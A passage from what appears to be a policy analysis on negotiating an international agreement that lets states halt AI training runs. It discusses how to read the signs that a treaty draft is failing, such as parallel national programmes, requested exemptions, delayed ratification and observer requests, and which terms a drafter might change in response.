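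A coalition of democracies seems to be D's best starting point if Washington is likely to bargain at all. If Washington would refuse any foreign halt right, the coalition can still prepare a draft for when the American position changes. An agreement between the two superpowers would do more to slow the race, but D might get no say in it.

### Notice when a draft is failing

Governments often signal that terms don't suit them before they refuse outright. Each of these signs points to a term that the drafter could change first:

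| Sign | Likely reason | Term to change first |
|---|---|---|
| The leading power keeps a parallel national programme | It expects long or strategic halts | Shorten lone halts, and make the ban on outside training bind its rival at the same time |
| It asks for exemptions | Certain runs are too valuable or too secret to risk a halt | Pay for idle machines, and let models already in use keep running during a halt |
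| It delays ratification | Its outside option is improving, or its legislature objects | Put an expiry date on the payments and chip supplies, or add an exit clause |
| Cautious states ask for observer status | They want the information but don't think the vote is worth the price | Lower the number of votes needed to extend a halt, and reduce the cost of a seat |
| They refuse to close their own programmes | They expect the others to ignore a halt | Give them physical control over some machines, and release them from their promises if a halt fails |

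E might run a parallel programme because it fears halts or because it intends to cheat. A drafter can test this by offering to limit any halt called by a single state to one week. If E still won't register the programme's computers and let inspectors in, the halt rule was probably not its main concern. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state caught breaking an agreement could rebuild trust by accepting more intrusive inspections for a time. E could offer to accept such inspections while it winds the programme down.

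Exemptions need the most care. If E asks to protect a hospital's AI system from a halt, D loses almost nothing by agreeing. If E asks to exempt military training runs or any run already under way, the exemption could cover the runs D fears. D should then prefer to pay E more or accept a shorter halt than grant the exemption, since a one-week halt on every run protects D better than a three-month halt on only the harmless ones.

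A delay in ratification is harder to interpret. If the Senate is holding up the treaty, as it did with the seabed agreement, better terms on halting may not win over senators who object to any foreign control. An exit clause could help, because senators would know the country could leave. If the government is waiting for its lead to grow, a deadline would work better. Without one, E can keep the offer open while its chance of winning alone rises, and it will then need better terms to join.

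A cautious state may ask for observer status simply because it can't afford to join. The drafter can find out by offering it membership at a lower price with the same vote. If the state still prefers to observe, it probably doubts that its vote would stop anything.
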